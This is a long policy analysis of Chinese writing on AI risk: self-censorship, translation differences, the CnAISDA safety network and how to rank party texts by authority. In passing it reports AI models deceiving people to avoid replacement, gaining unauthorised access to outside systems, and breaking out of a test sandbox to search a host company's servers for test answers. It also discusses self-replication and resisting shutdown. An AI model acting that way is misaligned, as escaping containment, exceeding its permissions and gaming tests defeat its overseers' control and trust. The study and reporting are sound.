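Without a survey of AI experts, readers have to look for signs of self-censorship in what the experts publish. An author can omit a politically dangerous subject or soften it, for example by warning that "automated systems" may harm minorities without mentioning the police who run them. An author can also describe the risk fully but place it abroad or in private companies.

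A long report on superintelligence from Fudan University is a good test, because almost any danger would fit its subject. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) released the report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), at the World AI Conference in July. It comes from the same centre as Yao Xu's report on trends in AI governance, but most of its authors are philosophers. One of its advisers, Duan Weiwen, works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhu used to work.

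In the report, Yang and colleagues discuss ordinary risks such as misinformation, invented facts, biased decisions, privacy leaks, unclear legal responsibility, and people losing skills as they come to depend on machines. They also discuss extreme risks, including AI agents that deceive or self-replicate, and ask whether people could keep overall control of a superintelligence. Their main idea is "spherical risk" (球状风险), which they base on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's work. They argue that people will live inside relationships with AI that gradually change how they think and feel, so the danger can't be treated as an outside event with a measurable probability.

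The report does not discuss misuse of AI by the Chinese state, surveillance inside China or Chinese military AI. The closest it comes is a bibliography entry for the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", which is mainly about companies.

Public material on these subjects was available. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study of how China uses language models to monitor ethnic minorities. It also notes that China declined to endorse an international blueprint for military AI in September 2024, and that neither China nor the United States joined a similar declaration in early 2026.

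Two omissions are easy to check. Yang and colleagues refer several times to the European Union's AI Act and its highest risk category, "unacceptable risk", but never explain what belongs in it. The category covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Their appendix lists the principles of AI rules around the world, including those in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, such as balancing development with anquan and encouraging innovation. It leaves out the requirement, which Wang describes, that AI services uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites subversion. This second omission may be innocent, because the appendix closely follows the article of the rules that sets out general principles, and the content requirement is in the next article.

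Softening is harder to identify. Yang and colleagues write that vulnerable groups suffer structural harm under "automated governance" (自动化治理), and ask who controls data, computing power and models. They list courts among the places where biased AI can do damage. This could all apply to China, but they name no Chinese agency or system. They may have chosen general language to protect themselves, or because philosophers often write that way.

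The signs of displacement are clearer. The report's main example of harm is the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, an American who had become emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and whose father sued the company. By contrast, Yang and colleagues praise the Chinese technology company Tencent in a footnote for its approach to putting values into products. They also borrow the image of Leviathan from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state with absolute power. Their "algorithmic Leviathan" is superintelligence in the hands of multinational technology companies, and they complain that a few "tech oligarchs" have left billions of people with no say over AI.

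Fear is only one possible reason for these choices. Much of the Western philosophy that Yang and colleagues cite is also about corporate power, and plenty of Western writing on superintelligence ignores police surveillance. The Gavalas case suits their argument about relationships unusually well. They are also bold in places. They propose that a committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public make the final decision when an AI system cannot resolve an ethical conflict, and they mention no seat for the party. The proposal may be too remote from current policy to worry anyone, but it is hard to explain as just repeating the official line.

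The report also includes a table that sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation. It recommends caution (审慎) with issues that could damage or reorganise the "basic order" (基础秩序), such as justice and social divides. Privacy and value alignment (making AI systems pursue human values) appear in another column, for problems that engineers can deal with and that do not affect this order. The caution may refer to how governments should regulate rather than to what scholars should publish. Even so, the table suggests that the report treats inequality as more politically sensitive than misaligned AI.

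Self-censorship explains the whole pattern better than lack of interest does. The report covers medicine, driving, finance, hiring and the courts, so a narrow subject cannot explain why the three most politically dangerous topics are all missing. But this is a judgement about one text, and other reports might not have the same gaps.

### Does fear hide concern about loss of control?

Loss of control is not obviously a forbidden subject. The Fudan report discusses it openly, and Yang had already published on it under his own name in an ordinary Chinese university journal. That article, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), reviews several ways to contain a superintelligence, including training it on poor data to slow its development. Yang proposes that a superintelligence should shut itself down when people order it to, without trying to talk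 them out of it or copying itself to survive. Zeng Yi raised similar dangers in *People's Daily*, and the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards included loss of control in its voluntary framework.

Criticizing surveillance seems to be much riskier than warning about loss of control. The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, wrote in July 2026 that critics of AI surveillance in China had faced censorship and reprisals. HRF (2026) gave no individual cases, but the claim fits the party's treatment of other critics. There is no comparably well-known case of a Chinese scientist being punished for warning about loss of control.

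Silence about superintelligence may reflect low interest. Yang and colleagues complain that most work on AI ethics contains little about it, and they criticise Western authors for the same neglect. Scholars everywhere tend to study problems that already exist, so a Chinese expert on medical AI might never mention superintelligence even without political pressure.

Fear may also suppress some of the concern. Concluding that China should slow down, or that a particular Chinese laboratory is careless, challenges a national priority or a state-backed institution more directly than warning that a future machine might escape control. Cautious authors had more reason to avoid such conclusions after the foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering" in September 2026. Most of the people known for speaking openly are also senior, and a young researcher can't tell whether someone without Zeng's reputation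 would have the same freedom. Vague limits produce self-censorship through this kind of doubt.

Self-censorship could also make loss of control more prominent, because it lets an author write about enormous danger without accusing any official. Someone who worries about unchecked power may find it safer to write about a future superintelligence than about the police. Loss of control would then take up a larger share of what is published even if nobody had become more worried about it.

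Better evidence would come from checking whether Chinese researchers who move abroad start to write about loss of control more than similar colleagues who stay. They should if fear had been hiding strong concern, but moving should make little difference if they were simply not interested. No such comparison is available, and it would be hard to interpret because people who move also join new colleagues with their own interests.

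Silence on AI risk in general is more likely due to low interest than to fear, because so many Chinese authors have written about loss of control without apparent harm to themselves. Fear is more likely to affect which details they include, especially about accidents and failures in Chinese systems. For example, the Fudan report shows that its authors take emotional dependence on chatbots seriously, but its use of an American example, the Gavalas case, isn't evidence that Chinese chatbots have done less harm.

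## Writing for foreign readers

Chinese institutes write some of their work on AI risk with foreign readers in mind, partly because the party expects them to increase China's discourse power (话语权). The last character, 权, can mean "right" or "power", and the party uses the phrase both for getting a hearing abroad and for setting the terms in which others discuss a subject.

Those terms affect which AI policies seem reasonable. Restricting China's supply of chips looks like a safety measure if people think of AI as a race between democracies and a dictatorship, but it looks selfish if they think of AI as a shared danger that a few rich countries are handling alone. Neither description settles whether AI could escape human control, so a Chinese author can sincerely fear that it could and still promote the description that helps China.

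### What China can gain from writing about AI safety

One gain is a seat in international bodies. In 2023 the British government invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy. China joined the other participants in declaring that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Zeng Yi later sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit. Foreign organisers of such projects need Chinese participants who know the subject, and publishing on it is an obvious way to become one.

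Writing for developing countries focuses more on access to AI than on catastrophe. At a September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi Jinping proposed an initiative on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. He also promised China's help in setting up an open-source community for the group, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). A Chinese expert who argues that open models are safe is therefore also supporting something China offers its partners.

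Fu Ying, the former diplomat, made that argument in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how she answered Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find the models' faults. Her conclusion suits Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models. Whether it is right depends on whether outsiders find and fix faults faster than criminals exploit them.

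Relief from American export controls is a more distant aim, since no safety paper is likely to persuade Washington to allow more chip sales. But if AI endangers everyone, scientists in rival countries need to work together, and trade restrictions make that harder. The state-backed laboratory BAAI has a direct interest in this argument because it is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to it.

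Chinese officials can also use AI safety to blame the United States, though they have other grounds for doing so. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories, and a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told it to stop "technological coercion". By raising safety, officials can also accuse American companies of rushing ahead with something that threatens everybody, a charge that other countries may find more persuasive.

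### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes

Chinese experts made their most organised attempt to join these discussions in February 2025, when they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Fu presented it as the Chinese equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues wrote a detailed study of the association, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

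They name four people as notable figures in building the association. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan, the head of I-AIIG, also advises the State Council. The other two are Zeng and Fu. Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she announced its creation in Paris and in her newspaper article.

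The idea of a Chinese safety institute became public in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up bodies that seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the institute. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The result was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose a winner. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. They also include, less expectedly, the China Center for Information Industry Development, another industry ministry body, which has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

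CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and experts, and it also advises the government. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In June 2025, it appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. By comparison, Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

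Singer and colleagues infer from this design, and from the leadership's emphasis on economic growth, that government backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The evidence for what the association does is stronger than the evidence for why officials approved it. A contest between rival institutes could also have produced a body with no staff and no power to test models, even if the leadership was worried about AI. Canada, France and India also chose networks of existing institutes. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. A wish to impress foreigners cannot easily explain that summary, because it was addressed to officials at home.

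Singer and colleagues also believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. The evidence for this is stronger because it begins years before the association existed. In 2019, Fu oversaw a set of AI principles that included keeping the technology controllable. In 2021, a committee chaired by Xue issued ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Few people would say this just to please a ministry that wanted faster growth. The association has since raised its founders' standing at home and abroad, so their later statements are weaker evidence of their concern than the early ones.

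The founders also adjusted their message for each language. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before anquan, while the English name puts "safety" first. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have done this to stress safety to foreigners and development to Chinese readers. The Chinese name follows the usual official order, so the English order is more revealing.

The proposal that CnAISDA distributed at its launch has similar differences. In the English text, countries are willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese text has AI "development and safety governance" (发展和安全治理). The English text also includes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which suggests defined limits, where the Chinese has only early warning (预警). Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, so the most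 alarming language was not reserved for English readers.

### Zeng Yi's interview in Chinese and English

A better test is a text that editors first published for Chinese readers and then adapted for foreigners. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* printed Zeng's interview about superintelligence on page 7. On 12 February, *China Daily*, a state-run English-language newspaper, published excerpts online with a note that the views "don't necessarily represent" its own.

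| Subject | Chinese original | English excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence" | "Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry" |
| Form | Questions and answers | One continuous text, without the questions |
| Who supported the call to halt superintelligence | A large number of scientists and well-known figures in politics and business | "some scientists", including AI pioneers |
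| Experiments in which models deceived people | Included | Cut |
| Failed alignment and loss of control as the central risk | Included | Cut |
| Some developed countries pressing the accelerator "to the floor" | Included, in a question | Cut |
| Who has most responsibility to prevent reckless development | States, especially "developed countries" with advanced technology | "countries with advanced AI technologies" |
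| Present training methods will probably fail for superintelligence | Included | Kept |
| Need for an effective international body | Included | Kept |
| Praise for China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Included | Kept |
| Better to go slightly slower | Included | Kept |

Except for its headline, the Chinese version is more alarming than the English one. Chinese readers learned that models had deceived people to avoid replacement, and that Zeng considered loss of control the central danger. English readers got the warning about "catastrophic consequences" without most of his reasons for it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the party wanted foreigners to hear about AI danger but did not want to worry its own public.

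The English version is also no better as propaganda against the United States, because it leaves out the interviewer's complaint about developed countries, which most readers would have taken to include America. The change from "developed countries" to "countries with advanced AI technologies" is more surprising. China calls itself a developing country, so the Chinese phrase exempts it from the special responsibility that Zeng describes, while the English phrase includes it.

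The need to save space may explain much of this. Cutting the questions also removes the remark about the accelerator, and a translator may have shortened "developed countries that possess advanced technology" without thinking about China's status. The loss of the experiments is harder to attribute to style, because they were the only concrete evidence in the interview. But they take up three sentences, and an opinion editor might have preferred Zeng's broader argument. Both versions keep the praise for the government's initiative, which an editor short of space could easily have dropped.

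Zeng's advice to slow down was not new to Chinese readers either. In May 2023, 沈 (2023) interviewed him for *Wenhui Daily*, a Shanghai newspaper, about why he had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He said companies were rushing to build large models while few people were discussing how to prevent the risks. He thought six months was too short to deal with those risks, but better than making no preparations. He also suggested that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. Zeng has therefore given similar advice in Chinese to a domestic audience for almost three years, so he is unlikely to have taken up the position in 2026 because it had become useful abroad.

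### How official translations differ

The softer wording about developed countries fits a pattern in Chinese diplomacy. In *What is Lost in Translation*, Mokry (2022) compared passages on the government's view of the world, its goals and its means of reaching them in the Chinese and official English versions of 91 speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019. She sorted the differences into minor ones that left the meaning intact, differences of degree, and substantive differences in meaning.

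Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation* found differences between the Chinese and English versions of more than half of the documents, and almost half contained at least one difference of degree or substance. The intentions that China signalled changed in 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences of degree. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version showed more ambition to depart from existing international rules. For example, the Chinese text of Xi's report to the 2017 party congress describes an intention to speed up the transformation of global governance, while the English text says that China has encouraged its "evolution".

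China Daily's treatment of Zeng resembles this in one respect, since the English is gentler towards rich countries. But Mokry studied complete translations of government statements, while China Daily published excerpts from an interview with a scientist. Her percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often newspapers alter writing on AI.

They also do not show that anyone intended to mislead. Bell (2022) reviewed disputes over the foreign ministry's translations and found that their quality varies and that they may change a message by accident, or perhaps on purpose. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the most important documents. A ministry translator cited by Mokry described colleagues weighing every word repeatedly. Random errors should also make the English version bolder about as often as milder, but the substantive differences did not follow that pattern.

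Readers who know no Chinese can find most such changes with machine translation, provided they have both versions. Mokry ran the Chinese originals through Google Translate and DeepL. Both programs revealed all the differences of degree, while Google Translate revealed about 95% of the substantive differences and DeepL about 97%.

### Twelve to eighteen September 2026

Translation affected the argument that began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking leading AI laboratories to slow down. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed within hours, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar steps. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) quotes the parts of the essay that concerned China. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He supported continued chip export controls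 and stronger measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He also wanted the United States and its partners to try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

Chinese officials were therefore answering both the claim that AI was advancing too fast and the claim that China must not lead. On Monday 14 September a reporter asked Guo about the matter. The business news service Yicai, citing state television, said the question was about American companies describing Chinese AI as a threat to the United States. Its summary didn't mention a slowdown. Guo replied that spreading "threat narratives of all kinds" (各种威胁叙事), which in this context means narratives about China as a threat, would only disrupt global governance.

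By the evening, the emphasis had changed. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the question included the calls for a slowdown, and the headline referred to "AI threat narratives", which could mean warnings about AI itself. The agency published its English story, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), half an hour later. It mentioned both the slowdown and Amodei's claim about China, but the word "fear-mongering" could lead English readers to think that Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI.

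Guo's answer the next day makes that reading less likely. Asked about the slowdown and China's view of the risks, he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", Xinhua reported. He also pointed to a new version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on the 14th. He did not endorse a slowdown, and he said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. The ministry probably objected more to the American terms than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

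Guo's two answers also fit a phrase Xi had used in July. In a speech in Shanghai, which *People's Daily* quoted in August, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. An official can cite "steadily" to support safeguards and "fast" to argue against a pause.

*Global Times*, a newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, took up the dispute in English the same day. On the 14th, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University. Xin complained that Washington's desire to contain China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside, and warned that rivalry could leave the major powers without basic safeguards. Chen also reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, and that OpenAI had rated its new model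 at the highest level of cyber risk. Chen's article treated the danger as real and blamed American policy for making it worse.

Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cast suspicion on the safety warnings themselves. It quoted Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, who thought that talk of runaway AI was a cover for companies protecting their investments. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "No company will actually slow down". Zhou Mi, from a trade research academy, blamed America's habit of zero-sum thinking. Qi presented Guo's statement of the 14th as a reply to the "slow down" narrative.

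The long article of 18 September expanded on the charge. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, noted that the essay came just before a planned sale of Anthropic shares and could be used to excuse weaker growth as responsible behaviour. Liu Dian of Fudan argued that new safety tests and audits would cost small companies more than large ones. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences and Liang Huaixin, who works on national security at a Beijing university, saw an attempt to control the industry's rules and preserve American dominance. This time the paper described Guo's statement as an answer to Amodei's claims about China, a description closer to the question Yicai had summarised.

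Some of these points are persuasive. Amodei did say that he wanted democracies to stay ahead, and the article could cite a former White House official, David Sacks, who also accused the companies of seeking rules that suited them. But the companies' motives do not determine whether their warning is true, and the article of the 18th has much less than Chen's on how the models behave. Events soon cast doubt on Ma's prediction as well. By 1 October OpenAI had announced a pause in training its newest model, after AI agents got round restrictions on their network access, although this was one company's response to an incident rather than the joint slowdown that Amodei wanted.

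### Did the experts change their minds?

*Global Times* became more critical of AI safety warnings over four days that week, mainly because it quoted different people. A foreign reader might instead conclude that Chinese experts had turned against the warnings. The three articles quote eight Chinese experts, and only Ma appears in more than one. His later remarks sharpened his position without reversing it, since he had already said on the 14th that AI should not become a tool for holding back competitors.

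The newspaper also chose what kind of expert to ask. It identified the eight as specialists in America, trade, industry, security or technology policy, and none as an AI safety researcher. Xue, Yao and Zeng do not appear, although Zeng had advised going slower in the same group's main newspaper eight months earlier. They may have declined to comment, or the reporters may not have asked them. Either way, the articles do not show what Chinese AI scientists thought of Amodei's proposal.

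People selected for quotation may still be sincere. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a widespread view in China that warnings of an AI apocalypse are remote and Western, and that the state could simply switch off a dangerous system. A *Global Times* reporter could easily have found honest sceptics. A trade analyst asked about American motives will also naturally talk about trade and motives.

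To find out whether opinion changed, a researcher would have to choose the experts before looking at what they said in September. Suppose she takes 30 Chinese scientists who wrote about AI risk between January and August 2026 and finds that 12 favoured slowing down. She then reads everything those 12 published in the following three months, in any outlet. If 11 still favour slowing down, opinion stayed the same and the newspaper quoted different people. If most now argue against it, their public position has changed, though she could not tell whether Amodei's remarks about China had persuaded them or the ministry's reply had frightened them. If most have stopped mentioning the subject, self-censorship becomes a more likely explanation, especially if they keep writing about other AI risks.

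She should also compare *Global Times* with newspapers for Chinese readers. On 1 October *Science and Technology Daily* asked in a headline whether AI development needed to slow down, given the frequent loss-of-control incidents, and the *People's Daily* website carried the article. Chinese editors could still raise the question publicly two weeks after the foreign ministry's reply, but the incidents the article opens with are all OpenAI's.

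## Judging how much authority a text carries

In September 2026 *Global Times* quoted experts who suspected American AI companies of exaggerating the danger, eight months after *People's Daily* printed Zeng Yi's advice to go slower. The party controls both newspapers, so ownership doesn't show which view, if either, was official. China watchers, the people outside the party-state who interpret Chinese politics largely from public texts, have a standard method for such cases, which starts with working out how much authority a text carries. A text is authoritative if it gives the position of the party or government rather than only its author's view.

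The method helps to show what the leadership thinks or plans, but not whether a warning about AI is correct.

### Origins in wartime propaganda analysis

The American political scientist Alexander George gave an influential early account of this kind of reading in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). During the Second World War, American government analysts had studied Nazi broadcasts for clues to German plans. George later compared their conclusions with captured German records and found that most of those he could check were right. He also argued that counting words can mislead, because analysts may learn more from one new phrase, or the sudden absence of an old one, than from how often a common one appears.

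In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller applied similar reasoning to the warnings Beijing gave in military crises from the Korean War onwards. As a crisis worsened, the wording tended to become harsher and the speakers more senior. A threat in a signed newspaper commentary therefore meant less than the same threat in a government statement.

Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy, sorted Chinese sources into three ranks in his articles for the journal *China Leadership Monitor*. The AI examples in the last column are not his.

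| Rank | Typical texts | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Leaders' speeches, party and government documents, ministry statements, *People's Daily* editorials | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Quasi-authoritative | Commentaries under known pen names in the party's main publications | A pen-name commentary in the party's theory journal, July 2026 |
| Non-authoritative | Articles and interviews in which scholars or journalists speak for themselves | Zeng's interview, January 2026 |

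George had the German records, and Godwin and Miller knew which Chinese warnings had come before the use of force. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. China has adopted few policies on loss of control that readers could compare with earlier articles, and its internal discussions remain secret. Success in reading military threats therefore only modestly supports using the method on AI.

### Identify, rank and compare

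A reader first identifies the author, the author's post, the outlet and section, and the occasion. The post usually matters more than the name. In March 2025 Wang Ying, an official at the state secrets bureau of the city of Xi'an, published an essay on how AI helps unskilled people carry out cyberattacks. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, the Beijing group Concordia AI considered the essay one of the clearest public statements on the subject by a Chinese official, but treated it as a limited signal because Wang held a local post.

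The section of a newspaper in which a text appears matters because the same paper can print both the party's editorials and an interview with a scientist. Editors sometimes add a label that makes clear whether a text speaks for the paper, as China Daily did when it distanced itself from Zeng's views. Timing can show whether the author was replying to something. An essay that appears a day after a foreign speech may be a reply to it, but a journal article published on schedule needs no such explanation.

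Next the reader ranks the text by authority. Different parts can rank differently, because a quotation from Xi has Xi's authority and the sentence after it may have only the author's. A text's formal rank can also understate its practical force. In April 2025 China released three national standards on generative AI that are officially only "recommended". According to AI Safety in China, companies treat them as requirements because they have to submit related test materials when they register their services.

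The last step is to compare the text's formulations with earlier ones. In May 2025 a government white paper on national security listed AI among the new technologies with "double-edged sword" effects. On 8 July 2026 Xi told a national science meeting that this effect was "increasingly evident". Both sources are authoritative, so the added phrase may reflect growing concern among top leaders, but a two-word change could also come from a speechwriter's habit.

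The white paper also called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI, but it named no specific AI risks. Many highly authoritative texts are this general because officials who speak for the whole government have to satisfy many ministries. Readers who want details usually have to rely on less authoritative texts.

### Five texts from 2026

Party publications and officials repeatedly discussed the dangers of AI in 2026. In June the magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿) published a forum of academics, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). *Qiushi* (求是), the party's theory journal, published Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) on 15 July and Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) on 16 November. The journal's website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) on 24 July. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on six risks in September.

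| Date | Text | Rank | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | *Red Flag Manuscript* forum | Non-authoritative | One contributor blames fear of AI on ignorance of the technology |
| 15 July | Wen Ping in *Qiushi* | Quasi-authoritative | People become dependent on algorithms; no runaway AI |
| 24 July | Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website | Probably quasi-authoritative, at the low end | A "real" risk, in the view of more and more people |
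| 13 September | Chen Yixin in *China Cyberspace* | Authoritative for his ministry | Not among his six headings |
| 16 November | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | Probably quasi-authoritative | Models show signs of escaping; human survival may be at risk |

### A sentence that moved up in rank

The editors of *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, wrote that they had invited three academics to discuss AI in the June forum "for readers' reference" (供读者参考), which makes the forum's rank unusually clear. Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University, describes AI as statistical modelling and a tool of production. He thinks panic about machines replacing people comes from not understanding the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. He calls for Chinese chips and software, a national computing network and smaller models suited to industry. He also wants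 systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response, to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable".

Wang Xiaowei, another contributor, is more worried than Yang, mainly about what people lose by relying on AI. They may confide in chatbots to avoid the effort that human relationships need, or let models do their writing and summarising until their own abilities decline. He uses Marx to argue that the public should control machines and that capital should not use them to dominate people.

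Wen Ping took up similar worries in *Qiushi* five weeks later. The newsletter Sinocism, which published a translation, identifies "Wen Ping" as a pen name used for commentary. Wen Ping fears that people will let algorithms make their decisions and end up as "data nodes" in systems they can neither understand nor question. Wen Ping's remedies are faster law-making, ethics review from research to use, legal responsibility for companies and better public understanding of AI. These deal with how people and companies use the technology, and would not stop a model that was already acting against its developers.

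Yang wrote that however ingenious the algorithms and however large the computing clusters, AI is still essentially materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. Wen Ping later used nearly the same sentence, with an added clause about complex model architectures, and did not name Yang.

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Wen Ping's writer may have read the forum, Yang may have helped to write the commentary, or both may have copied an earlier text. The two magazines have the same publisher, so any of these is plausible. In any case, a reader who had ignored the June forum because of its low rank would have missed wording that soon appeared in the party's main theory journal. Because of the reuse, the two texts also don't count as independent judgements about what AI is.

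### An American incident and an official formula

*Qiushi*'s website published an article on loss of control of AI after an incident in mid-July. Two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke out of an isolated system, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan compares them to a student who leaves the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

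Zhong Yan clearly explains why this matters. The models meant no harm and were only pursuing their goal and removing whatever stood in the way. The commentary illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the planet to do so. It also points out that hundreds of small steps, each apparently safe, may together produce a result the system's designers never imagined. The commentary presents both sides of the debate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

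In the commentary, Zhong Yan writes that American policy pays too little attention to safety and cites the incident as proof, but also criticises the European Union for regulation so strict that it hinders innovation. This makes China's approach look like the sensible middle, which serves *Qiushi*'s interests. Zhong Yan's requests are fairly specific. Leading companies should put guardrails on their models and deploy the most advanced ones safely. Developers of AI agents should define what an agent may decide, keep a record of its actions and warn of risks. Zhong Yan also says that refusing to develop AI is not an option.

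One passage in the commentary sounds more official than the rest. It calls for a system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and for keeping AI always "under human control" (处于人类控制之下). Qing Yuan repeats the passage word for word in November, along with a sentence against countries that put their own *anquan* above that of others. Both authors quote Xi's 17 July speech in Shanghai near the passage, so it probably comes from that speech, though it could come from another official document.

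Some of this wording is older. The Politburo had already called for monitoring, warning and emergency response at its April 2025 study session, and the 2021 ethical norms had called for human control. Yang used the same three systems in June 2026 but ended with "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase that can refer to China's sovereign control over its technology. "Under human control" is harder to read that way, because it contrasts people with machines. The change fits a growing concern with loss of control, but one professor's wording in June is not enough to show that the official wording had changed by July.

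### A minister writing for his ministry

Chen holds the highest post among the five texts' known authors and is also his ministry's party secretary. His essay appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), an outlet of the internet regulator. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, notes that Chen follows all the conventions of official language, cites Xi's thought on making China a cyber power, and reuses phrases from the July speech.

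The borrowed phrases make it less likely that the essay was a reply to Amodei, who had called for a slowdown the day before. Chen's staff could have prepared an essay based on the July speech at any time that summer, and a minister would be unlikely to write and clear a six-part essay overnight.

Foreign coverage that week shows the risk of relying on one authoritative text. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) cites Chen's essay and describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart. A day earlier, the newspaper's news report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

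Both descriptions can be true. Chen's ministry is responsible for countering spies and hostile forces, so he has good reason to write about AI's threat to the party's rule and little reason to write about alignment. Two days after his essay appeared, the foreign ministry called for safeguards against loss of control. Chen's essay is therefore strong evidence of what his ministry fears, but weak evidence that the government as a whole dismisses loss of control. Halter goes further, treating the party's political control as the main concern in Beijing, and may be right about which danger leaders find more pressing.

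### "Intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The warning that attracted the most attention came in Qing Yuan's long article of 16 November about global governance. Most of the article is conventional. Qing Yuan describes forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital investment in the industry, and criticises export controls and small "club" arrangements that leave out poorer countries.

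Qing Yuan goes much further in one sentence, stating as fact that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan is more tentative about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), during which AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and this might even threaten human survival.

An "intelligence explosion" is a specific process in which AI systems improve themselves, become better at improving themselves and so advance faster and faster. The usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for a bomb going off. In *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that some Chinese readers understand another term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean just a period of rapid progress.

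Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution (自我进化) and that existing tests can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. This supports the stronger translation but doesn't prove it. The choice of translation affects how the danger would arise more than how serious it is, because the wording about human survival is clear either way.

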